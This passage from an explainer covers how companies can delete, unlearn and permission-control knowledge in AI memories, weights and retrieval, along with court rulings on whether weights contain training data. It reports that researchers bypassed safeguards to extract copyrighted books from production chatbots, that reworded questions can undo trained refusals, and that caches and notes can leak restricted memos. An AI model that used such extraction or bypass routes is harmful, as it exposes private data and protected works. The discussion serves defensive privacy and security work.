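where k₁ to k_m are the keys of everything the model read when it wrote the note, s is a secret value for the note itself, and H is a one-way function that mixes them. If one of those keys is gone, nobody can compute k. The client's message therefore takes the summary and the regional profile with it, and the company doesn't have to find them first.

These are the numbers of planted secrets that an attacker could still learn something about, given every file and the current keys:

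| Method | 35 secrets, notes by a 1.5-billion-weight model | 71 secrets, notes by a 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, linking each note to the three most similar items | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, linking each note to everything the model read | 0 | 0 |

Only the last version comes with a proof, and it deletes many notes that had nothing to do with the secret. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a note that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about

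(1 − p)^f.

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 messages has a 16% chance. When the 7-billion-weight model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, its notes drew on 181.5 messages on average, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes. When it read only four messages at a time, the same deletion rate destroyed 3.8% of the notes.

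Shorter windows also gave better answers. On a 0 to 100 scale for overlap with the reference answers, answers based on notes from four-message windows fell from 31.8 to 30.7 after deletion, while those based on notes from whole sessions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and brought the whole-session score back to 27.9.

Linera's guarantee assumes that nobody has an old key. If last night's backup includes the key file from before the deletion, the old key can open the client's record again, so the company has to store the keys separately. The guarantee also doesn't cover another message that repeats the fact, or a model that learned it in training.

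### Cleaning the notes and the weights together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, argue that notes and weights have to be cleaned together because each can restore what the other has lost. If last spring's adapter still contains the client's address, the assistant may write it into a new note. If an old note survives, the next round of training may put the address back into the weights. They call this backflow. Their method works as follows:

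1. The software puts the unwanted memories on a blocklist, which it checks at every search.
2. It follows a dependency graph from these memories to the summaries, reflections and other items derived from them. (Reflections are conclusions that the agent has drawn from earlier exchanges.) It deletes items that depended only on the unwanted memories and marks affected reflections as outdated.
3. It deletes the memories and their embeddings, and rebuilds the vector index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
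4. It fine-tunes the model so that its predictions on the forgotten questions resemble those of an untrained network, while ordinary training on other questions preserves its abilities.

The notes come first so that the training can't pick the facts up from them again.

The second step is less strict than Linera. A summary of ten clients' orders still has nine valid sources after one client asks for deletion, and it may still contain her address. The paper's formal definition requires removing such a summary, but its procedure keeps items that other memories still support. Rewriting the summary from the other nine clients' records would remove her data and keep the rest.

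Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions, using a model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. After they deleted 100 MedQA questions, the memory's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on the others hardly changed. But the complete agent still answered 73% of the deleted questions correctly, down from 89%.

Most of that drop came from changing the weights. Cleaning only the memory left the agent at 86%, while changing only the weights brought it down to 74%. This is likely with exam questions, because they test general medical knowledge and the same model answers 78% of MedQA questions correctly without any memory. The 73% score therefore doesn't mean that the deletion failed. It may even mean that the method removed too much, since the agent scored 92.5% on similar questions it had never stored.

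A client's address is different because a model can't infer it from general knowledge. Removing it from the notes should be enough if the company has never trained a model on her record. But last spring's adapter was trained on that record, so cleaning the notes isn't enough while the adapter is in use.

### Models that learn to look facts up

Both parts of the job would be easier if the model had never stored the facts in its weights. Limited memory language models aim for this from the start of pretraining. Zhao and colleagues built the first ones by having a language model convert facts in Wikipedia into entries with an entity, a relation and a value, such as "K-20, curing temperature, 62 °C". Their model learned to write the entity and relation as a query and read the value from a database of 54.6 million entries. But many facts don't fit this form, and a badly worded query can miss an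 existing entry.

*Co-LMLM*, from July 2026, presents a version that needs no written query. Before training, software marks every span of text that states a fact. In "K-20 cures at 62 °C", it puts an opening marker before "62 °C" and a closing marker after it. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t; θ), summed over all positions t that are not in M,

where M contains the tokens of the marked facts and the closing markers. A surprising "62" therefore adds nothing to the loss, and training doesn't push the model to memorise it. The opening marker does count, because the model has to learn when to look something up.

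When the trained model produces an opening marker, the software takes the model's hidden state (the list of numbers in its last layer at that point) and searches the database for the closest match. For every marked fact in the training text, the database stores a hidden state, the fact's exact words and a link to the source document. The software inserts the words stored with the closest hidden state, and the model continues from there.

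For this to work, hidden states that call for the same fact have to be close together. During training, each marked fact comes with a question that it answers, such as "At what temperature does K-20 cure?". The model processes the question too, and a second loss pulls the two hidden states together. For a fact f with its own question q, one half of this loss is

−log [ exp(f · q / τ) / Σ_k exp(f · q_k / τ) ],

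where the sum runs over all the questions in the batch and τ is 0.07. The other half swaps the roles of facts and questions. Suppose there are only two questions, and the similarity is 0.8 for the right one and 0.5 for the wrong one. The fraction is then 98.6% and the loss is 0.014. If both similarities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.69.

Billions of words were too many to mark by hand, so Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 60,000 documents, and two smaller models trained on these marked the rest. In a check of passages from 25 Wikipedia articles, the smaller models missed 19 of 723 facts. A missed fact goes through ordinary training, so the language model being trained may memorise it. Some of the generated questions also gave away a fact that appeared later in the document.

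### How much stays in the weights

The *Co-LMLM* experiments compared models with 360 million weights, trained on the same Wikipedia text with and without the database. They then switched off lookups to see what the model could still answer. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with database | Co-LMLM without database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
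| PopQA (rarely read subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a factual sentence) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (true claims in biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The fall from 31.4 to 6.0 on TriviaQA shows that the model depends on its database. It is weaker evidence that the weights are free of facts, because models this small memorise little anyway. Even the ordinary model, which could store facts in its weights, scored only 7.5. A larger training run on web text is more informative. In that run, the ordinary model scored 18.6 on TriviaQA, and Co-LMLM without its database scored 9.2, about half as much.

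The T-REx results support the same conclusion. Without its database, Co-LMLM scored well over half as much as the ordinary model. Some of that score is probably guesswork, since one test sentence requires the profession of an Indian born in 1968, and a model can sometimes guess "actor". On FactScore, Co-LMLM without its database did better than the ordinary model. FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are true, so a model that makes vaguer claims could score higher without knowing more. Still, some facts very likely remain in the weights, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for their own model.

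TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, is the more relevant test for deletion. *Co-LMLM* added these authors' biographies to the database and fine-tuned the model on them with the facts masked. Deleting the entries for 5% of the authors then made the model pass the benchmark's test for forgetting, without further training or loss of other abilities. NPO, which changes the weights, damaged the model's knowledge of the remaining authors.

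Zhao and colleagues checked directly whether fine-tuning of this kind stores the facts. With ordinary fine-tuning on the TOFU authors, the loss on the factual values fell quickly, which means the model was memorising them, but with masking the loss stayed high throughout. This is the best evidence that a company could fine-tune a model on its archive without teaching it the clients' addresses. But TOFU doesn't test whether further training would bring deleted facts back.

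Deleting an entry also doesn't determine what the model will say instead. If no remaining entry is similar enough to the query, Co-LMLM answers from its weights. Otherwise, the software inserts another entry, so a question about the deleted client could return a different client's address. In a sample of 45 wrong answers on PopQA, 32 came from a lookup that returned the wrong thing. The company would also have to delete every entry that states the fact, although the links to source documents make these easier to find. Zheng and colleagues note that, in their image models, deleting a stored example achieves nothing if the model has learned to ignore the store. They prevent this by hiding each example's own entry during training, so the model has to use the others.

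*Co-LMLM* also reports that its model, trained on web text, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is misleading as a measure of ability, because SimpleQA is meant to test what models know from their weights and Co-LMLM looked the answers up in a database. Without the database, it scored 0.5%.

A fairer comparison is with ordinary retrieval. SmolLM2, an existing model of the same size that had trained on about 40 times as much text, was given four Wikipedia passages per question:

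| Test | SmolLM2 with retrieval | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| PopQA | 36.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA | 17.9 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| T-REx | 86.7 | 54.5 | 86.5 |

Looking up single facts worked better on the tests of rarely read subjects and hard questions, and retrieving whole passages worked better on the other two. A company that only wants accurate answers has little reason to give up ordinary retrieval. The reason to choose Co-LMLM would be that a deletion leaves less of the knowledge in the weights.

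For now, the chemical company can't buy such a model in a useful size. The largest in these experiments have fewer than 400 million weights, and the tests mostly cover facts like those in Wikipedia. A maintenance log that explains why a pump failed is harder to divide into marked spans than those facts are. The company also can't convert an existing model, because the masking has to begin with pretraining.

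Fine-tuning causes a further problem because it alters the hidden states that serve as queries, which may no longer match the stored entries until the company rebuilds the index. Changing the embedding model causes a similar problem in ordinary retrieval. *Co-LMLM* leaves open how best to keep an index working as a model changes.

### Memory tables that nobody can read

Some new models also have a separate memory but store it as learned numbers. One such design is Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) explains, the software takes the last two or three tokens at each position and uses a hash function to convert them into row numbers in a large table. It fetches those rows and adds their contents to the model's computation in a few of its layers, so the model doesn't have to use its other weights to recognise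 common phrases. In one model described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the table holds 18.5 billion of the 39.5 billion weights.

Memory layers are similar, except that the model selects rows by comparing its internal state with learned keys. *Co-LMLM* groups both designs with other learned memories that people can't directly inspect or edit.

An Engram row is a list of numbers adjusted in training, like any other weights, and it corresponds to a short sequence of tokens rather than to a fact. The company could work out which rows the model fetches when it processes the client's name, but nobody could read her address in them, and part of the address may be stored in the rest of the model. Setting the rows for her surname to zero would also change what the model writes about everyone else with that name. Because a hash function can send unrelated phrases to the same row,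 it might change what the model writes about unrelated subjects too.

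## Whether weights legally contain the data they were trained on

When the client asks the chemical company to erase her record, the company clearly has to delete the file on its server. Whether it must also retrain last spring's adapter depends on whether the adapter's weights legally contain her data. If they do, her rights to erasure, access and correction apply to the model itself; otherwise, those rights cover only the training files and what the assistant writes about her. Copyright law raises a similar question, because storing or sharing a model that contains a copy of a book may count as copying or distributing the book.

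### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, the person may have withdrawn consent, or the data may have been used unlawfully. Exceptions include data that an organisation has a legal duty to keep, so the company might have to keep the client's invoices for the tax office while erasing the rest of her record.

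The article covers personal data and doesn't mention models. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost and time. Otherwise, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

### Hamburg's answer and the European one

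In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. The client's surname might be split into three tokens, each of which also occurs in thousands of unrelated words. The authority argued that the weights only encode how such tokens relate to one another across the whole training text, and that no weight refers to her. It concluded that storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR. People can still request information, deletion or correction for a system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

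The point about tokens is weak by itself, because splitting a text into tokens loses nothing. Software can rejoin the tokens, just as it can restore a text file from the number codes for its letters. The important question is whether the weights lead the model to output a text's tokens in the right order, and for some texts they do.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and told authorities to assess each model separately. According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries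 are both insignificant.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between these. It holds that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they occurred often in training. A prompt gives access to them, so whether they count as personal data depends on how likely anyone is to use that prompt in a particular application. This fits the technical evidence better than a general yes or no, but it means that the same weights could contain personal data when one company uses them and not when another does.

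The chemical company's adapter would probably fail the EDPB's test, because the company trained it to answer questions about the archive, and an employee who asks for the client's address may well get it. The company could also afford to retrain the adapter without her record. The developer of a large base model would find this much harder, but an EDPB task force on ChatGPT wrote in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

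### Privacy law since 2024

Hamburg's position has weakened. The Hamburg authority itself reportedly gave it up in 2025, at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts. That July, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a public consultation on what should follow. California had already amended its privacy law in 2024 to cover personal information held in AI systems that can output it.

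Most complaints have been about what chatbots write. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included true details about his family. An authority could act on such a complaint without deciding whether the weights contain the man's data, because the false answer is itself information about him.

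In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR under which a developer that finds sensitive data, such as health information, in a model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers. The proposal therefore assumes that a model can contain personal data.

### Munich and London

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and it gave recognisable versions of the lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that the models contained the lyrics and that this was unlawful copying.

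The court first found that the model had not produced the lyrics by chance, because they were too long and complex. It then relied on the EU law definition of reproduction, which covers copies in any form. A copy must be physically fixed, and people must be able to perceive it, with technical aids if necessary. The court held that nobody has to identify where in the model a lyric is located. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image in which the information is scattered through the file.

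OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show that a user could do this, it presented a riddle with thirteen questions whose answers, put together, produced lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's plain questions were nothing like the riddle. OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that it covers copies made to assemble the training data, but not copies that remain in the model afterwards.

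The court also said that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to the weights could extract it. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing lyrics would therefore not remove the copy. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the case, the photo agency Getty Images accepted that it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain, and dropped its claims about training. It still argued that importing the model was unlawful because the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument because the weights had never contained or stored copies. The judge accepted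 that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy, but only if it is in fact a copy.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty did not argue that the model was or included a copy of its photographs, but that the statute does not require one. The High Court therefore did not have to weigh evidence like GEMA's. An English court could still find that a model's weights contain a protected work if it saw the model reproduce that work on request.

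### Appeals and later rulings

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court, LG München I, ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. It barred Suno from storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth as parameters in a model in Germany. GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and the model produced the music. They repeated the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. That makes the evidence less direct than in the OpenAI case, though GEMA argued that the lyrics hardly determine the tune. The ruling is not final either,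 according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle for all member states whether weights legally contain their training data, but its first case on chatbots may not do so. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher objects to the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the court that the questions about training are hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. Szpunar nevertheless discusses them and concludes that training a language model involves acts of reproduction. His opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they can decide the case without ruling on what weights contain.

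### How much of a book is in the weights

The Munich judgment covers nine lyrics. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation in 200 books and 14 models. For each passage, they computed the probability that a model would continue it with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book:

p = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50),

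where each probability depends on all the text before that token. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of 87% per token. As a check, they tested a novel published after a model's training. Apart from its copyright notice and well-known quotations, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one per cent, so chance can't explain the higher figures.

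They then calculated how much of each book lay within such passages. This table gives the percentages for two books, using stricter thresholds of 1% and 50%:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

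All three models had trained on both books. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the Llama models, was hardly memorised, and the same is true of most of the 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in the whole collection they came from, but it had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book and of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also had the model write out the whole *Harry Potter* book, and the result was nearly identical to the original.

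Popularity probably explains much of the difference, since text from famous books appears on many websites. The developer's choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The measured share of a book that a model can reproduce can vary severalfold with the counting method. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B's standard continuation matched *The Great Gatsby* in 7.2% of passages. Counting every passage that the model had a realistic chance of reproducing raised the figure to 20.9%.

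Commercial services add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025. These are the shares of the first *Harry Potter* book that they recovered, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words:

| Model | Share of the book | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
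|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Extraction recovered 10% or less of most of the other books in copyright, and all four models are now old. But the Gemini result cost only $2.44 in usage fees. A court deciding which means people are reasonably likely to use would have trouble dismissing an extraction that cheap as disproportionate effort.

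Fine-tuning can bring out text that a model does not normally produce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on an author's work reproduced up to 60% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. That text must already have been in the weights, like the facts that returned in Deeb and Roger's relearning tests. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from.

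### What the measurements can settle

Critics of the Munich ruling accept that models memorise some text but deny that this amounts to storing a copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, objects that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. It also cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per weight. That is far too little to hold all the training data, but it does not show that any particular book is missing. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

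The objection about fragments is stronger. A model may have learned a short passage from a quotation elsewhere, and some of the passages that Cooper and colleagues found in several models were famous quotes. Long, nearly exact passages are much better evidence because they show that the model can reproduce the work, although a court still has to decide whether that ability counts as a copy.

In the United States, that decision could affect what developers may publish. By January 2026, two judges had held that training can be fair use, with limits, and both noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' answers. Cooper and colleagues argue that the analysis may differ for an open-weight model, because the developer gives the weights to other people. If those weights contain a book, each download might count as distributing it. Damages can reach $150,000 per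 work, and a court could order the model destroyed. But memorisation varies so much between books that one author's evidence has little bearing on another's claim, which makes class actions difficult.

These measurements are less informative about personal data. The client's address is much shorter than 50 tokens, and the GDPR covers it in any wording. Low scores on a test for copied passages would therefore not show that the adapter contains none of her data.

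### Documents and prompts

The legal position of a document store is simpler because nobody has to prove that the client's record is in it. The company can show her the file, correct it and erase it, but it must also find the copies in logs and notes. Even Hamburg's paper accepted that her rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. If a sales assistant pastes her record into a prompt, the prompt contains personal data for as long as the company keeps it.

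Copyright law also applies to retrieved text, and a licence for one use of a document may not cover others. The supplementary agreements that songwriters signed with GEMA in connection with the Suno dispute list training and fine-tuning, the processing of context information, and output as separate uses. If the company's archive includes a supplier's manual, the company should check whether its licence covers storing the manual, giving passages from it to a model, and training a model on it.

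Retrieval can infringe copyright even if the weights contain none of the copied text. In *Like Company*, Szpunar treated retrieval-augmented generation as an online use of press articles, and found that whether the technical copies made along the way are lawful depends on the circumstances. Gemini's use of articles to answer questions may breach the publishers' rights, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026). But with a document store, the company can see which documents it copied and delete them if the licence runs out.

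## Controlling who can see which knowledge

A company may have to keep a board memo in its system but let only six people read it. The company's file server enforces this with an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open each document. If a seventh employee tries to open the memo, the server checks the list and denies her access, however she words the request.

Suppose the company included the memo in the training data for last spring's adapter. The assistant now runs every employee's question through the same weights, which contain no list of authorised readers. The company could instruct the model to discuss the memo only with the six authorised readers, or train it to refuse everyone else. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes training of this kind, in which about half the examples end in "Access Denied" because the user's role doesn't permit the question.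 But training only makes "Access Denied" a likely continuation, just as it does "62 °C", and a differently worded question can make the refusal unlikely again.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this approach in *Permissioned LLMs*. They divided texts into groups, put a label such as "use domain 1" in front of each training example, and fine-tuned one adapter on all the examples. They then checked whether the model, given one group's label, predicted that group's training text better than another group's. The average scores were between 0.50 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The labels differed by only one or two tokens and had little effect on the models' predictions. Other wordings might work better, but they would still be instructions that a user can try to override.

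Two newer methods, *Permit* (2026) and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adjust the model's internal values according to the user's permissions. *No More, No Less* proposes limiting which of the model's internal computations a request can reach. These controls are harder to bypass through prompting than an instruction is, but the memo stays in the shared weights, and somebody with a copy of the weights could presumably run the model without the controls.

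### An adapter for each group

The alternative is to keep each group's knowledge in separate weights and use ordinary software to choose which to load. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman, Khan and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter for each of 21 websites and treated each site as a permission group. The software compares each request's embedding with samples from each group, rules out the adapters the user may not use, and loads the best match among the rest.

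Four models received the first half of documents from the training data and were tested on how well they predicted the second half. Their predictions were scored by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Base model | Best match, all adapters allowed | Best match, right adapter blocked | Two best matches averaged |
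|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Blocking the right adapter made the predictions much worse, as it should. But the software loaded the wrong adapter instead, which may have caused some of the difference. Fleshman and colleagues don't give results for the models without any adapter, so we can't tell how much.

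The last column shows a problem for a real company, where an engineer who also sits on the safety committee belongs to two groups and needs the knowledge of both. The right adapter was one of the two in at least 82% of cases, yet averaging them removed nearly all its benefit. For three of the four models, the result was worse than having no access to the right adapter.

Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve such users. The software can switch on both adapters and average their effects, merge the two into one adapter in advance, or use a new adapter trained on both groups' documents. They asked questions from the user's own groups, and measured how many more the model got exactly right with the user's adapters than with those of other groups. These are the differences in percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

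| Questions | Both switched on | Merged | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| WMDP (hazardous subjects) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

A small difference here means that people with permission gain little from it. It doesn't indicate a leak, because no adapter had trained on documents from outside its groups. Switching on several adapters at once failed badly beyond two groups, but adapters trained on the combined documents still worked well with more than four.

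But n groups can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten groups. Jayaraman and colleagues expect organisations to use far fewer. If the chemical company needed adapters for 30 combinations, each covering half the archive on average, training them would cost about $4,200 with the chips running at their full rated speed. To delete a client's record, the company would then have to retrain every adapter trained on that record.

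Dividing the documents also leaves each adapter with less to learn from. On SimpleQA questions that were not in the training data, a single adapter trained on all ten groups got 17% exactly right, and the separate adapters averaged 2%. *DOMBA* (2024) also found that separate models for each access level can be much less useful. Its own method combines the predictions of two models trained on different access levels, using an average that stays close to the lower of the two probabilities. The harmonic mean is one such average:

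P = 2ab / (a + b).

If one model has learned a figure from the memo and gives it a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 0.1%, the combined probability is only 0.2%. Everyone can use the combined model, but even the six can't get the memo's figure from it.

Better ways of combining adapters may help. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) combines the adapters' responses, weighting each by its similarity to the question, and matches or exceeds earlier mixing methods on two datasets. But *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that a more elaborate geometric merging method gave virtually the same results as ordinary averaging.

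Jayaraman and colleagues proved that, with their methods, every answer depends only on the base model and the adapters trained for the user's own groups. The proof assumes that the surrounding software identifies the user correctly. It also takes the assignment of documents to groups as given, so if the minutes of an open meeting quote a restricted memo, the adapter for all employees can learn the quotation.

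### One model for people who can read all of its training data

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. The company then has to choose a set of documents and a set of people who can all read every document in it. Finding the largest such pair is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each access control list in the archive, the software collects all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds anyone else who can read them all. It then picks the pair with the highest number of people multiplied by number of documents.

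Suppose the company has 200 employees and only three different lists:

| List | People | Documents they can all read | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 200 | 4,000 | 800,000 |
| Engineers | 40 | 4,600 | 184,000 |
| The six | 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The software would choose the first row, and the memo would stay out of the weights. Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's service for fine-tuning models on a customer's documents, uses a version of this method. An administrator can also name the users first, and the software then selects the documents that all of them can read.

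Under this rule, a new employee with the standard permissions can use the model immediately. But if the company makes one of the 4,000 documents confidential, everyone who loses access to that document also loses access to the model until the company retrains it. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to later work.

### Experts that the company can remove

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides the model itself. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Every data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on private data. The experts can be combined without joint training because each was trained to work with the same frozen model.

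For each expert i, the router stores a vector r_i, which starts as the average embedding of some of that expert's documents. The router scores the expert by the dot product r_i · x, where x is the model's internal representation of the current token. A correction term keeps private experts from being chosen too often. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. Deleting an expert's weights and r_i removes it from the model without further training.

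Adding seven private experts raised the average score on a broad set of tests from 42.4 to 52.4. The paper reports a 41% gain, but these averages give a gain of 24%. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8 to 49. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of news writing but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Anyone who can use an expert may still be able to extract its training text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, prompted the model with 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations per document. With the mathematics expert, the model closely reproduced the text of 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one document can change the model. Bhatt and colleagues object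 that company secrets are often spread over many related documents, and that limiting their combined influence would make the model nearly useless.

Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, more than 1,600 times the size of the chemical company's archive, so the design is better suited to the data of a publisher or hospital group than to a memo that only six people may read.

### Checking permissions during the search

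With retrieval, the company can keep the kind of check that its file server already makes. When the software splits the memo into 14 chunks, it attaches the memo's access control list to each one. It checks the user's identity against these lists before putting any passage into the prompt. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for company AI systems, also takes account of location, contracts and the purpose of the request. It recommends logging the user's identity, the decision, the reason for it and the version of each source.

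The software can apply the lists before or after the search. Filtering afterwards is simpler, because the search covers the whole index and the software then discards what the user isn't allowed to read. But if the seventh employee asks about the future of hall 3, the memo's chunks may take up 14 of the 20 results, leaving her with six passages. A contractor who can read 2% of the archive would typically get none. A user who gets unusually few results may also guess that a secret document exists.

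Filtering before the search leaves all 20 places for passages the user can read, but ignoring the forbidden embeddings breaks links that an HNSW index needs for searching. The software can avoid this by following those links without returning the forbidden text. Filtering before or after the search protects the memo, as long as the filter runs before the language model reads any passages.

*ARBITER* (2025) adds language-model filters to the ordinary permission rules. In tests on invented roles and documents, 85% of its decisions were correct. The filters may be useful for an email that quotes the memo but has no access list. They would be a poor replacement for checking a name against an access list, which is always right if the list is correct.

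The assistant has to pass each user's identity to the document server. A common shortcut is a service account, a single login that lets the assistant read everything. The server then receives the same login for every employee, so it can't apply its own rules about who may read what. If it receives each user's identity, it can refuse access to a restricted document even when the search software makes a mistake. This matters most for agents that search files with grep, because they bypass the index and any access lists stored in it.

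Those stored lists are copies, so they can go out of date. If a director leaves the board on Monday and the index updates its lists on Sunday nights, she can still find the memo for almost a week. Checking the 20 selected chunks against the server's current lists would prevent this with little extra work.

### How one open route leaks the memo

Suppose the search filter now works perfectly. On Tuesday, one of the six asks the assistant what the board has decided about hall 3. The software stores the answer in case someone asks again, and saves a note in hall 3's project memory, which 30 people share.

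On Wednesday, the seventh employee searches for the memo and finds nothing. Then she asks the assistant what the board has decided about hall 3. If the answer cache matches questions by wording alone, she gets Tuesday's answer without the software running the filtered search. If the company has fixed the cache, the assistant may still read the project note before it answers. If the company has fixed that too, last spring's adapter may supply the figure from its weights.

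The company therefore has to apply the permissions to every copy. A stored answer should be available only to people who can read everything that went into it:

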